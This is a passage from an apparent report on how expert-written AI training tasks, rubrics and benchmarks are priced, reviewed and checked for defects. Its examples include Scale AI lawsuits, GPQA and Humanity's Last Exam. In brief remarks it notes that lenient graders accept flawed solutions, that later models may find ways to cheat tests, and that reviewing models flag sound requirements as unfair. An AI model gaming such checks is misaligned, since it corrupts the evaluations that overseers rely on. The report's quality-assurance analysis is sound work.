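Workers have challenged some of these practices in court. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2024, a former contributor alleged that Scale AI docked pay when a task ran past the company's time estimate, took periodic screenshots and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which the court preliminarily approved, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel, a law firm, represents employees in such cases, so it has an interest in presenting the settlement as a warning to other companies.

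Mercor faced three class actions in the six months before Dzieza's article. In May 2026 another suit, *White v. Mercor.io*, alleged that the company had wrongly classed more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*.

The main question in all these cases is whether the workers are really employees. California presumes that they are unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how they do the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that they run independent businesses doing the same kind of work. A data company will struggle to prove the second, since its business is selling what these people write. Time targets and screen monitoring also make it harder to prove that the company doesn't control how they work.

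Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and paid rest breaks. If the courts decide that authors are employees, the company would owe Chris for the hours worked off the clock, and targets that people can meet only by working unpaid would no longer save it money. Penalties of three tasks' pay would also be very hard to defend, because they could easily push someone's earnings below the minimum wage. Even low-paid data work can raise minimum wage problems. Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered the same work at $16, which was below California's minimum.

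### Experiments on pay and quality

Researchers have tested how pay affects quality mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied how much they paid people to put traffic images in order and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. In the puzzle experiment, though, paying people for completing a quota produced better work for less money than paying them for each word they found.

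Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work rather than higher pay for everyone in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, with more hopeful results. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks, including proofreading, provided they were large enough for people to notice. The standard workers had to meet mattered less than the bonus's size. On other tasks the bonuses had no effect, and the researchers concluded that a bonus helps only where extra effort produces better work. They also found that people on Mechanical Turk already behave as if their pay depends on quality, because they know a client can reject poor work.

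Both findings plausibly apply to expert authors, but to different defects. A bonus or a longer time target should reduce errors like a stray digit in an answer key or a contradiction between two criteria, which, like typos, anyone who looks long enough will probably find. It will do much less about a physicist's mistaken belief that everyone uses her sign convention, because she could check for another day without noticing the problem.

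Ho and colleagues could also pay for true quality because they could check each proofreader's findings against known errors. A data company has no list of known errors for a new task. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) looked for a way around this in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, which compared many financial and social incentives for a job that involved judging website content. The most effective incentives combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Paying task writers when a blind solver agrees with them follows similar logic, but it also penalises a writer who is right about something that most of her colleagues get wrong.

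*An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Rogstadius et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which people worked more accurately when they believed their work would help others, while higher pay mainly affected how willing and how quick they were to do it. Task writers like Katya, who don't know whose AI they are training, have less reason to believe their work helps others. Confidentiality agreements also stop them from showing their best tasks to a future employer. Data companies therefore give up two inexpensive motives for careful work, a sense of purpose and a professional reputation, and have to rely more heavily on pay and surveillance.

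Mechanical Turk workers earned cents for jobs that took minutes, whereas an expert may have hundreds of dollars at stake on one task. Most of these experiments also varied the pay of people who had already signed up, so they provide little evidence of how pay affects who signs up. Offering $170 an hour instead of $40 may attract a better physicist, even though it probably won't make the same physicist more careful.

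Paying by the piece can work when defects come to light. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied an American company that replaced car windshields and switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44%, and quality didn't suffer. But a badly fitted windshield leaks or breaks, the company knew who had fitted it, and the installer had to redo the job in his own time. A defective training task may never cause a noticeable problem, and if it does, the problem is hard to trace because the model has usually been trained on thousands of other tasks as well.

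No data company seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns authors on one project to a short or long time target, then has other experts audit the tasks without knowing which target each author had. If the true defect rates were 30% and 5%, about 35 tasks from each group would usually be enough to show a difference, provided that each task came from a different author. Telling 15% from 10% would take about 700 tasks per group, which is more than most projects could afford to audit.

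## What do experts miss in their own tasks and rubrics?

Better pay and more time won't prevent every mistake, because experts leave out things that seem obvious to them.

### Unstated assumptions

The CritPt question with two possible energies, mentioned earlier, concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet whose atoms sit at the corners of hexagons. Each atom's spin interacts with the spins of its three neighbours, through a different spin component along each of the three bond directions. The author set the strength of all three interactions to 1, specified a small lattice and its boundary conditions, and asked how many states share the lowest energy, how many of those are classed as flux-free, and what that energy is to three decimal places.

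The prompt doesn't include the formula for the energy, which has one term per bond, equal to minus the interaction strength times the product of the two spin components. Some physicists write the components as Pauli matrices, whose values are +1 and −1, so a matching pair contributes −1. Others use spin operators, which are half as large, so the same pair contributes −(½ × ½), or −¼, and the total energy is a quarter as large. The two counting answers stay the same because dividing every energy by four doesn't change which is lowest.

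The physicist who repaired the question for Ansari and colleagues' Yale-led audit added the missing equation and a line identifying its symbols as Pauli matrices. The question's author had specified three decimal places, so the omission was probably not carelessness. Someone who has written the same equation for years may no longer notice that it is a choice.

Missing assumptions can also hide a wrong answer. A CMT-Benchmark question asked which of several statements about a quantum magnet were true. One statement gave a field strength at which the excitation energy vanishes, which is correct for a one-dimensional chain, but the question didn't mention a chain. When the reviewer added this and the other missing assumptions, the number of true statements rose from two to three.

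Psychologists and economists call the underlying bias the curse of knowledge: people who know something overestimate how much others know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company reports. They gave 51 students financial reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The researchers modelled each guess as

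guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction.

A student who ignored the extra information would have a *w* of 0, and one who assumed that everybody had it would have a *w* of 1. If the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, a student with a *w* of 0.4 would guess that the group had predicted $3.40. The students' guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, even though they got a dollar for each guess within 10% of the first group's prediction. Telling some of them that prediction after each guess made no clear difference. Students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions showed about half as much bias.

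The bias persisted even though everyone in the experiment earned money for accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much worse unpaid students would have done. Camerer and colleagues also suggest how the bias could work. One report mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A student who knew about the rise might assume that anyone would have noticed that line in the report. Similarly, an author who knows her answer may think that a passing phrase in the prompt makes her convention clear.

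Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford found a much larger gap. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners succeeded 2.5% of the time. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* gives the total as 120 songs, so listeners named three. A written prompt contains far more information than a rhythm, so prompt writers are unlikely to misjudge by this much. But like the tappers, they can't set aside what they know, because they already have the answer when they read the prompt.

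Authors can find unstated assumptions by showing the prompt to someone who hasn't seen the answer and asking for a list of every assumption that person had to make. As with a blind solve, it helps if the person's background differs from the author's. The author can then state each assumption that would change the result. Model attempts can also reveal missing assumptions. If half of them give one energy and the rest give exactly four times as much, the prompt almost certainly doesn't specify a convention that it needs to.

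### Knowledge that experts use but don't report

Experts also make decisions without noticing. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for identifying these decisions, and surgeons have used it to learn what they leave out when they teach.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the recordings with them, asked about each decision, and turned the answers into a checklist of steps and decision points. The table shows how much of the checklist each surgeon had covered while teaching.

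| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The study had only three surgeons and one interviewer, and the checklist came from interviews with the same surgeons, so there was no independent standard. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study of an emergency operation to open the airway, improved on this by using three additional surgeons to build the checklist. The surgeons who taught the procedure left out 73% of the decisions on average. In interviews, they described 44% of all steps without prompting and 66% with it. Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research* that experts generally leave out about 70% of the decisions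 in complex tasks.

An expert who writes a rubric is describing how to do her job well, and any decision she leaves out becomes a missing criterion. The lawyer in the first section might always check the definitions at the front of a contract before she relies on any clause. If she does this without thinking, her rubric may not mention it, and a model that skips the check won't lose points.

Authors probably omit less than 70%, though. They write at a desk with time to revise, whereas the surgeons were talking while they operated, and much of what surgeons know is manual skill. Many of the omitted steps also wouldn't belong in a rubric that grades only the finished memo. But decisions usually affect the finished work, and they were among the things surgeons omitted most.

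It is better to interview an expert about a real case than just to ask her to "be thorough." One way to do this is the Critical Decision Method, described in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. In *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011) used it with 24 consultant surgeons, who each recalled an operation, picked out the important decisions and discussed them in detail. For the contract project, an interviewer could ask the lawyer about a negotiation in which her first reading turned out to be wrong. The interviewer would ask what she looked at first, what made her suspicious and what a junior colleague would have missed, then compare her answers with her rubric.

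The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, recommends a much fuller version, which typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. Interviewers go through the procedure step by step and ask the experts for examples of good and bad performance, errors they have seen, and the most critical step. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work. No data company could afford that for a single task, but across the 500 contract tasks, 30 hours at $150 an hour would cost $4,500, or $9 a task. However, all 500 rubrics would then share any mistake in the checklist.

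*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis which found that instruction based on interviews to draw out experts' unspoken knowledge improved learning by 0.87 standard deviations, enough to move an average trainee to about the 81st percentile. The meta-analysis measured how well people learned, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with rubrics.

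### Faults in the criteria

In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* (Auriel), a training data practitioner blames many bad rubrics on outsiders who research a profession for an afternoon.

In Auriel's example, an outsider checks that a contract exists, has the expected sections and falls within a word count, while a senior partner asks whether its indemnification clause limits liability appropriately and whether its non-compete clause is enforceable. This is one person's opinion, without data, but the contrast is convincing because a model can learn to satisfy all of the outsider's criteria without learning any law.

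The partner would still have to write down what counts as appropriate for this client, or a grading model couldn't apply the criterion.

Experts can also take a prompt too literally. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric that rewards beginner vocabulary fits the words of the request but not the user's needs. Surge AI's rubric writers therefore read several model responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

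The most detailed criticism of expert rubrics comes from finance. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts write general guidance and AI models use it to research and write a rubric for each question. Three analysts compared its rubrics with expert-written ones on 45 questions from three public benchmarks, without being told which was which. In 135 judgments, they preferred the automatic rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with seven ties. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because the analysts worked in-house for the team and the two kinds of rubric used different point formats.

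Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual errors:

- A rubric about the burger chain Shake Shack applied changes in head-office and pre-opening costs to restaurant-level profit, which excludes both.
- One about Intel stated that revenue had fallen in two divisions in 2024, when it had grown in both.
- One about Tesla gave a figure for fourth-quarter car sales that didn't fit the other figures in the rubric. One analyst identified it as the third-quarter figure.

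Three in 45 is a minimum, because Lee and colleagues didn't check every value. One analyst judged the Shake Shack rubrics on how they distributed points and preferred the expert version, without commenting on the error.

Expert rubrics in two of the benchmarks often had no tolerance range, so a grader had to decide whether a slightly different figure was close enough. The automatic rubrics had ranges, but one analyst found 1% too wide in some cases because it could accept a calculation that used 365 days for a company's fiscal year. A 52-week fiscal year has 364 days, so that mistake changes a daily average by less than 0.3%. An author can avoid both problems by calculating the answers that the most likely mistakes would produce, then setting a range that allows for rounding but excludes those answers.

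Neither kind of rubric gave credit for later steps that were done correctly but used an earlier wrong result. Suppose a valuation has five steps, each worth one point and each using the result of the previous one. A model that copies the wrong revenue figure in the first step and does everything else correctly gets zero, the same score as a model that cannot value a company at all. To separate them, the author could word the later criteria as "multiplies its own revenue estimate by the growth rate", but the grader would then have to redo the arithmetic.

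Experts can also make the opposite mistake and give too much credit for steps. Under one expert's rubric, an answer that stopped halfway and gave the user nothing useful could still earn half the points. Mehta and colleagues warn that breaking criteria into very small pieces can reward answers that are confidently wrong. If the lawyer split her main criterion into "mentions clause 9", "mentions clause 12" and "mentions a cap", a memo wrongly claiming that the cap doesn't apply to data leaks would earn all three.

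The analysts found similar faults in the automatic rubrics. Some gave points for inputs nobody had requested, while others combined steps so that a grader couldn't tell where a calculation had gone wrong. In a question mostly about how a share price reacted to a new chief executive, half the points were for the executive's name and start date. One analyst couldn't see why some rows were worth 2.8 points and others 4.4. Rubrics written by a model therefore still need to be tested.

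### One solution treated as the only one

An expert usually writes the rubric with her own solution in front of her, and can easily turn the choices she made in it into requirements. Surge AI's workflow carries this risk because its experts write each rubric against a reference response.

The lawyer's rubric gives five points for wording that removes or raises the cap on liability for data leaks. Another good lawyer might doubt that the vendor would agree to that, and instead require it to buy insurance that pays the hospital directly. That lawyer's memo would lose the five points, although the hospital might be just as well protected.

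When several methods are legitimate, Lee and colleagues' system stores a separate accepted value for each. A response can use any of the methods but can't switch between them partway through. The same approach would work for the Kitaev question, where the key could list both energies, each with its convention. In a rubric about the debt of the shopping company QVC, a reviewing model also removed a requirement to take every input from an official filing, because that requirement wasn't in the question.

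Task authors can't list every valid approach in advance. A blind solve gives them at least one approach they didn't choose, which they can score with the rubric. If a good solution scores badly, they should suspect the rubric first.

### Trying a rubric on known responses

The best general test of a rubric is to use it to score responses whose quality the experts have already agreed on, including good, bad and merely plausible ones. One of the finance analysts said that the choice of rubric matters little when an answer is good, and that a rubric is useful for catching weak ones.

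The lawyer could try her rubric on four memos. The first is her own reference memo. The second is her colleague's three-page memo, which explains the cap, recommends insurance and mentions the renewal clause. The third is a polished two-page memo that explains the cap and mentions the renewal clause, but calls the cap standard and advises the hospital to sign. The fourth, also two pages, mentions the renewal clause but praises clause 9, misses the cap and advises signing.

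| Memo | Quality | Original score | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's reference | Good | 17 | 17 |
| Colleague's, with insurance | Good | 11 | 16 |
| Explains the cap but advises signing | Plausible | 12 | 4 |
| Misses the cap and advises signing | Bad | 4 | −4 |

The original rubric ranks the plausible memo above the colleague's good one, so training would favour the worse advice. Each criterion looks reasonable alone, and the grading model could apply all of them perfectly. The lawyer sees the fault only when she compares the totals. She changes the rubric to award the five points for any specific way of covering losses above the cap, and to deduct eight points for advising the hospital to sign without one. The good memos now score far above the other two.

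Scoring whole responses shows whether the criteria add up to a sensible judgement. It complements the test in which Surge AI's authors edit a response and see whether the verdict changes, to check that the grader applies each criterion correctly.

Lee and colleagues used the same idea to compare ways of generating rubrics. Human experts had already scored pairs of responses to ten finance tasks, and the researchers counted how often each method's rubrics ranked a pair in the same order as the experts. Ignoring ties, their system agreed with the experts on 22 of 26 pairs, the best competing method on 20 of 26, and a rubric written by a model in a single step on 16 of 27. The test was too small to show a clear winner between the top two. The experts had scored the responses with their own rubric, so any fault in it would have affected their order.

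For a single task, a handful of responses can reveal a serious fault, but the lawyer shouldn't write all the bad memos herself. She will fill them with mistakes she has already thought of, which her rubric probably catches. Memos from other lawyers and from several models are more likely to contain something she didn't expect. She should also decide which memos are better before she sees their scores, or she may talk herself into agreeing with her rubric.

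## What does each layer of review catch?

Even a lawyer who tests her rubric this carefully will miss some of its faults, so data companies use programs and human reviewers to check each task before delivery. The programs, which are cheaper, usually run first. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding benchmark, programs checked a task each time its author changed it, and human reviewers saw only the tasks that passed.

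### Automatic checks of form

A program can confirm that the files open, that the rubric's points add up and that the grader accepts the reference solution. In the contract task, it could also confirm that every clause the rubric cites exists in the draft agreement. These checks cost almost nothing and sometimes find serious faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, failed the tasks' own tests. Some may have failed only because the researchers' computers were set up differently, but a developer that trains on those tasks could have the same problem.

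Programs can check quotations too. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents rather than experts to build finance and law tasks from public documents. Software compared every quotation with its source and rejected about 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law. But such a program can't tell whether an accurate quotation supports the conclusion drawn from it.

### Peer review with the answer visible

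In ordinary peer review, a second expert reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, then approves the task or sends it back. For *Xpertbench* (2026), where most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria, at least one other expert in the field read each rubric and sent it back until no problems remained. Reading a task usually takes far less time than solving it, and works well for catching faults that are visible on the page, such as contradictory criteria.

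A reviewer who can see the answer tends to follow the author's reasoning and may not ask what else the evidence could mean. Chen and colleagues measured this with AI agents. In their normal process, one agent wrote a reference answer from quoted evidence, a second answered from the same evidence without seeing the first answer, and a third compared the two. The team collected 133 defects that this blind method had exposed, then gave the faulty answers and the evidence to two inspecting agents, one after the other. The inspectors found 57% of the defects, questioned the right item but misdescribed the problem in another 11%, and missed the remaining 32%.

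The inspectors found most of the numerical errors but missed 16 of the 28 cases in which the evidence also supported a different answer that the grader would have marked wrong. The test included only defects that the blind method had already found, so it can't show which defects a reader would catch and a blind solver would miss.

Human reviewers also vary a good deal in what they flag. Two people with backgrounds in finance checked 186 of Chen and colleagues' finished tasks and could see the answers and sources. One flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged five, including four that the first had also flagged. One of the two then re-examined all 15 and confirmed problems in 12, so the less critical reviewer had missed at least seven. In nine of the 12, the scoring required more than the question asked for.

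### Blind solve

A blind solver gets only the prompt and the files, and has to make every decision the author made. If the prompt omits a convention or the answer key contains a mistake, the solver's answer will usually differ from the key. In Chen and colleagues' system, blind solving exposed a defect in 5.9% of candidate finance tasks and 16.2% of candidate law tasks, after programs had checked the tasks' quotations and arithmetic.

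Blind solves are much worse at catching lenient graders. A competent solver submits good work and it passes, so nobody learns that padding would have passed too. Blind solves also miss overly strict graders unless someone uses the grader to score the solver's answer.

The main drawback of a blind solve is its cost. For the contract task, it means writing the whole memo, which might take four hours and cost $400 at $100 an hour. It therefore makes sense to save blind solves for tasks that have passed the cheaper checks.

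### Adjudication

When a task's author and solver disagree, the answer key may be wrong, the solver may be wrong, or the prompt may allow both answers. A senior expert has to decide which. *APTER* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which experts examine cases where they disagree with the grading model and classify each one as a bad response, a bad judgement by the grader, a flawed rubric, or a flaw in the general criteria behind the rubrics. A flaw in the general criteria deserves the most attention because it can affect every rubric based on them.

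Adjudication costs little per task if disagreements are rare, and it can save sound tasks from a mistaken reviewer. But adjudicators see only disputed tasks, so they never see a task whose author and solver agree on a wrong answer.

The rule for settling disagreements can also make a rubric worse. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only criteria that had consensus. This removes personal preferences, but it could also remove a criterion that only the more careful expert noticed. If one lawyer spotted the cap in clause 12 and the other didn't, a strict consensus rule would delete the criterion about the cap, which is the most important one in the rubric.

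### Review by a model

Models are good at comparing the parts of a task. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave leading models the prompt, reference solution, grading script and software settings for each of 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks over several rounds, but the models found 12 defects that the creators later confirmed. One prompt named a data file that the reference solution didn't use. Another required drugs to be written in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script checked for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet".

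A test on 50 bioinformatics tasks better shows how much models miss. Other experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and five models together found 20. All five also found that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged.

Running the five models on all 50 tasks cost $14.38, or about 29 cents a task. The time people spend reading the output is a larger expense. The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. But Tu and colleagues say one pass through the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions took under an hour.

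The share of a model's objections that are false depends partly on how many defects are left to find. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 56 major faults that their AI auditor had reported in well-known benchmarks, and judged 73% of the reports correct, or 91% counting partly correct ones. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 of their finance tasks, which had already been through several layers of review. Both models found all five problems the human experts had found, but they also raised nine and seven false alarms respectively, often by treating an ordinary requirement about precision or format as unfair. Well over half of each model's flags were wrong, although each objected to fewer than a quarter of the sound tasks.

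Models are least reliable where a reviewer might most want help, such as in checking mathematics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested models on research papers without planted errors. A panel judged that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to machine learning papers, compared with 3% of their general objections. Models can also accept too many wrong answers. In *UQ* (2025), a study of very hard questions, only 40% of the answers accepted by the best model-based checker were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but any checker will struggle when few of the answers it sees are correct.

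A model may also share the author's mistake, especially if the author used a chatbot. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, three leading models reviewed benchmark questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. The report acknowledges that this method can't detect a defect in a question that every model answers "correctly". Tests with planted errors may hide the problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that errors planted by a model may be easy for other models to notice, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

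The safest arrangement is probably for models to flag possible problems and people to decide what to do about them. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a model to flag suspect criteria, but only to prioritize them for human review. An expert then kept, reworded, split, merged or deleted each one, and an independent reviewer ran the model again on the result. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

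### Trial runs

Attempting a task can expose faults that reviewers miss when they only read it. Wang and colleagues' auditor reviewed tasks with and without records of models attempting them. On average, reading the task alone revealed about half of the major problems found with the records.

Using attempts from several different models helps when repairing rubrics. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried two repair methods on the same 259 rubrics, one using attempts by three different solvers and the other using a single attempt. The first method changed 29 rubrics and the second changed 30, but only nine rubrics were changed by both. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 repairs made only by the three-solver method and judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful. They also found that the reference answer itself was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases.

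Ordinary attempts at a task reveal a lenient grader only if someone inspects the ones that pass. A more direct test is to alter a correct solution slightly and see whether the grader still accepts it. *Veritas* describes 133 altered solutions to 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, of which the official tests accepted 44. A manual check found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, so the tests should have rejected the other ten.

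Buyers need model attempts anyway to measure the pass rate, so much of the extra cost is in reading the records of those attempts. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark of long monitoring tasks, reports that its developers attempted most tasks themselves and ran AI agents on the whole set repeatedly. They used coding agents to help read the logs and stopped when new runs turned up few or no new problems. Trial runs show only what current models do, so a later model may still find a way to cheat that none of them tried.

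### Why a second layer adds less than expected

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks have a defect, and authors repair every defect that a reviewer finds. A first layer that catches 70% leaves 60. If a second layer catches half of those, 30 remain, or 3% of the batch. In general, two layers reduce a defect rate *d* to

d × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂),

where *c₁* is the share of defects that the first layer catches, and *c₂* is the share that the second catches of those the first missed.

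A company is more likely to know the share of defects the second layer catches on tasks that nobody has reviewed. Suppose that is also 50%, or 100 of the original 200 defects. If the first layer also catches 94 of those 100, the second adds only six, and 54 defects remain, or 5.4% of the batch. The second layer catches only 10% of the 60 defects that reach it, so testing it on unreviewed tasks would make it look five times as useful as it is.

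Layers overlap this much when they have the same weaknesses. Two reviewers who read the author's solution can follow its reasoning and miss the same gap, and two physicists trained in the same tradition may not notice a missing convention. If both reviewers have five minutes, neither will check a derivation that takes an hour. Paying reviewers by volume has a similar effect. A reviewer who gets $25 a task earns $100 an hour by spending 15 minutes on each, but only $25 an hour by spending an hour. Approving a task is also quicker than objecting to it, because the reviewer has to explain and defend an objection.

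Results from Tu and colleagues' five models give a rough measure of how much the models' misses overlap. Each model found between eight and 13 of the 24 issues in the bioinformatics tasks. If their misses had been independent, the five together would have missed about one issue, but they missed four. The numbers are small, though they fit what one would expect from models trained on much of the same text.

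Adding a different kind of check is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same one. Chen and colleagues also examined 50 tasks that a model had written without the team's safeguards. A review with the reference answer visible found 12 tasks where that answer was defective, and solving the tasks without seeing the answer revealed four more.

Extra layers of review also reject more good work. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of the sound tasks, 27% of the sound tasks will draw at least one wrong objection. Without adjudication, the company would lose those tasks or pay authors to make unnecessary changes.

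### Two documented processes

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both had experts check other experts' work, but in very different ways.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checks | One to three reviews, then approval by organisers | Two blind solves, with a revision after the first |
| Time per expert check | 3–5 minutes | Roughly 15 minutes |
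| Duty to solve the question | None if it would take over 5 minutes | Always |
| Reported disagreement | 15.4%, after authors' replies | 35%, or 26% without solvers' admitted mistakes |

In the first round of HLE's review, Phan and colleagues asked reviewers to check that the answer was plausible, unless they lacked the background or the check would take them past the five-minute limit. Reviewers who doubted the answer could mark the question "unsure". In the second round, organisers and the best first-round reviewers chose the final questions and could see the earlier comments. Their scoring guide gave higher scores to difficult and interesting questions but didn't include an instruction to check the answer, so a long derivation could pass both rounds unchecked.

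After release, the organisers offered a bounty for reported errors and had students solve a sample of questions in full. This was a much stronger check, but it came late and covered only part of the set.

In GPQA, an expert answered each new four-option multiple-choice question without seeing the key and gave feedback, the writer revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with access to the web. They spent more than 35 minutes each on average and got only 34% right. Their low score showed that the answers were hard to look up, but it didn't show that the keys were correct, because non-experts also fail when the key is wrong. GPQA therefore paid writers bonuses both when experts agreed with the key and when non-experts missed it. It also offered the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, so they were unlikely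 to fail for lack of effort.

The experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. GPQA then reviewed all their comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74%. GPQA treats this as an estimate of how many questions have a single objective answer, and so as a rough ceiling on meaningful scores. The estimate could be too low, because experts don't recognise all their mistakes, or too high, because some will pick the keyed answer by luck.

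HLE's disagreement rate comes from a sample taken after the organisers had cleaned up the set, while GPQA's covers every question its writers submitted, including those later filtered out. HLE's lower rate therefore doesn't mean its questions were better.

Most people now use GPQA's "diamond" subset, which keeps a question only if both experts chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best model scored 95.45% on this subset as of September 2026. A model that reasons correctly would rarely match a wrong key, so few of the keys are likely to be wrong, although some models may have memorised answers that have long been public.

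Blind solving still let some errors through. One question about quantum computing misused a technical term, and the option marked correct contained a wrong coefficient. The second expert pointed out the misused term, but the process had no revision after that stage. The first expert had noted that a solver could find the intended option by elimination. A model that had to write out the answer could not have used elimination.

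GPQA took about two hours of paid time per question, at nearly $100 an hour. At the same rate, two 15-minute blind solves for each of the 13,000 questions that reached HLE's reviewers would have taken 6,500 hours and cost about $650,000. Blind solves for only the final 2,500 questions would have cost about $125,000, a quarter of HLE's prize fund. HLE's questions may well take longer than 15 minutes to solve, but leaving blind solves until last would still cut their cost by the same proportion.

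### Data companies' own accounts

Scale AI says AI agents check each piece of work against the project's rules, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Before it uses the agents, the company requires them to match expert reviewers on its pre-delivery checks. This is a sensible minimum, but agents that meet it could still miss whatever human reviewers miss.

Scale AI also says that the developers it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That figure depends on how closely the developers check the data. If a developer's checks catch one defective task in five and reject nothing else, a 3% rejection rate means that 15% of the delivered tasks were defective. The 97% covers all of Scale AI's work for these developers, including simpler jobs such as ranking responses. Neither Scale AI nor Surge AI, whose workflow appears in the first section, seems to have published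 how many defects each of its layers finds.

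## How can reliability be estimated without an answer key?

A data company can estimate how accurate each reviewer is by having several reviewers judge the same tasks separately and measuring how often they agree. It has to estimate because nobody has a list of the defects in a new task, so it can't count the ones each reviewer misses.

### Three reviewers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge the same tasks sound or defective. Assume that their mistakes are independent, so Ana is no more likely to be wrong on a task because Ben is. Assume also that their mistakes are symmetric, so each reviewer has the same error rate on defective tasks as on sound ones. Two reviewers with accuracies *a₁* and *a₂* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

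agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The formula becomes simpler with *c* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right:

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

Three reviewers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of tasks, Ana and Chloe on 66%, and Ben and Chloe on 62%, the products of their *c* values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her *c*, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her *c* is 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Chloe.

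The equations have a second solution, in which every *c* is negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends the idea to any number of raters but has the same ambiguity. To rule out the second solution, the company has to assume that its reviewers do better than a coin toss.

It also needs many shared tasks. The formulas in Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran's *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) give the estimate of Ana's accuracy from 100 shared tasks a standard error of about 8 points, nearly the whole gap between her and Ben. An answer key for the same 100 tasks would reduce the standard error to 3 points. Matching that precision without a key therefore takes about seven times as many tasks.

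The method can still work when its assumptions don't fully hold. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), the same three researchers tested it on image comparisons, image filtering and students' grading of each other's work. The raters all agreed on some items and split almost evenly on others, so their errors were not independent. The margins of error were still about right or too wide, except for some in the grading data that were slightly too narrow. For image filtering, the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct, so that test couldn't show when the majority was wrong.

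### When reviewers share a mistake

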